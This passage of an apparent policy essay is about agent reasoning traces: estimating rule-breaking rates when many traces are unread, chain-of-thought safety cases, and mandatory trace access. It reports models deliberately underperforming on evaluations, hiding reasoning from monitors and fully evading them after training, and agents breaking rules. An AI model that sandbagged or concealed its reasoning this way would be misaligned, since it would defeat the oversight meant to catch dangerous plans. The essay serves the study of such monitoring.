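> Reviewers read the raw traces of 4,000 of our 10,000 agent runs and found 40 in which the agent broke a rule, so at least 0.4% of all runs did. We could not read the traces of the other 6,000, which include 92% of long runs. If hidden runs broke rules as often as visible runs of the same length, the overall rate is about 4%. The overall rate is below 2% only if hidden runs broke rules less than 0.44 times as often as this assumes, and above 5% if they broke rules more than 1.28 times as often. These figures assume that agents wrote down what they did and that our reviewers judged every trace correctly.

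The floor of 0.4% needs only the reviewers' 40 findings to be correct, so confirming them with a second reading of those traces would be enough to support it. The original 1% is not supported. "More than 2%" and "less than 5%" are each supported only if an assumption holds, but the tipping points show that the first is much more robust. A statement that marks a link as assumed should therefore also report how wrong the assumption would have to be for the claim to fail.

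A developer can publish the hidden share and the tipping point without giving rivals anything to train on or attackers anything to use, and it plainly has the counts. Readers can therefore apply the 1981 argument almost in full when a developer publishes a trace-based rate without these figures. For a developer that can read every trace, the equivalent disclosure is the share it actually read and how it chose those traces.

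### Where the claim enters a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that its AI system will probably not cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sketches one in two parts. The developer first shows that the model cannot cause the catastrophe without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch the dangerous reasoning if the model wrote it down. The trace can be an incomplete account of the model's thinking, as long as the model cannot plan the dangerous act without exposing the plan.

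For the first part, evaluators test dangerous capabilities with the trace switched off. They can overestimate what the model can do without a trace if it reasons in its answer instead, and underestimate it if the model deliberately performs badly or if they remove meaningless filler text that some models can use for extra computation. This part has probably become harder to establish since Schulz wrote, given the nearly empty traces from GPT-6 Astra.

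For the second part, evaluators try to help the model evade the monitor, for example by describing how the monitor works, suggesting ways to hide reasoning and giving the model private space to plan. Schulz argues that if any prompt enables the model to evade the monitor, a developer should assume the model can do so in wide use. In earlier experiments, enough training against a monitor produced complete evasion, so the developer also has to argue that ordinary training did not apply similar pressure.

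The effect of the hidden share depends on how the developer uses the monitor. In a control case, the monitor has to stop dangerous runs as they happen. The company in our example could read only 8% of its long runs. If dangerous runs were as likely to be readable as others, a monitor that caught 90% of the dangerous plans it read would stop only about 7% of those in long runs. The company therefore cannot make a control case itself. The provider can, because it has the raw traces, but it would have to show that its monitor reads all of them.

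In a trustworthiness case, the developer searches for bad tendencies before release and argues that the model would not choose to cause harm. If the developer claims that reviewers found no such tendency, the report should state directly beneath that claim who chose the transcripts, how many nobody read, and how much worse the unread ones would have to be to change the conclusion. A low average rate of bad behavior is not enough to support this argument, since a single run could be catastrophic.

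### Proposals for access, and objections to making it mandatory

Legal rules on AI mostly do not cover reasoning traces. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing compute thresholds, including the EU's, are based on the computation used to train a model and place no requirements on individual uses of it. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing models in use, including checking that their traces can be monitored. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but it is ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model and wants to cheat.

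In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo consider voluntary agreements, national rules and international rules. Which they favor depends on the "monitorability tax", their term for what a developer gives up to keep traces readable, relative to the benefit to society. If the tax is high, a developer that keeps its traces readable may lose to rivals that don't. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards and that governments build the means to verify compliance.

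The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body, also wants evaluations published but does not recommend publishing traces. In its January 2026 issue brief, it argues that public disclosure would create pressure to "sanitize" the reasoning. Such pressure can increase silent shortcuts, as happened during Google's accidental training penalty. Having assessors read traces confidentially largely avoids this pressure, but it could return if regulators punished developers for what a trace contained instead of for what the agent did.

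A different weakness of confidential access is that the public has to accept the assessor's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop on that basis. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so even an auditor with complete access could have nothing definite to check. The problem is easier to solve for misbehaviour rates, because a developer can publish the sampling plan, the counts and the definition of misbehaviour while keeping the traces secret.

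Mandatory access also raises privacy problems, since agents' traces can contain whatever their users typed. A small random sample exposes fewer people than continuous monitoring of every request, and the assessor could read it on the provider's premises. A burdensome rule could also backfire if only models with readable reasoning were inspected, because developers would have one more reason to build models that reason without text. A rule that covered all capable agents and required developers to explain missing traces would avoid rewarding that choice.

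Finally, an assessor has to know that the traces are genuine and complete, because the 1981 argument depends on readers being able to check what a seller discloses. Anthropic already sends customers encrypted copies of reasoning. An assessor could in principle pick runs from customers' logs, have Anthropic decrypt them and compare the text with Anthropic's records. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
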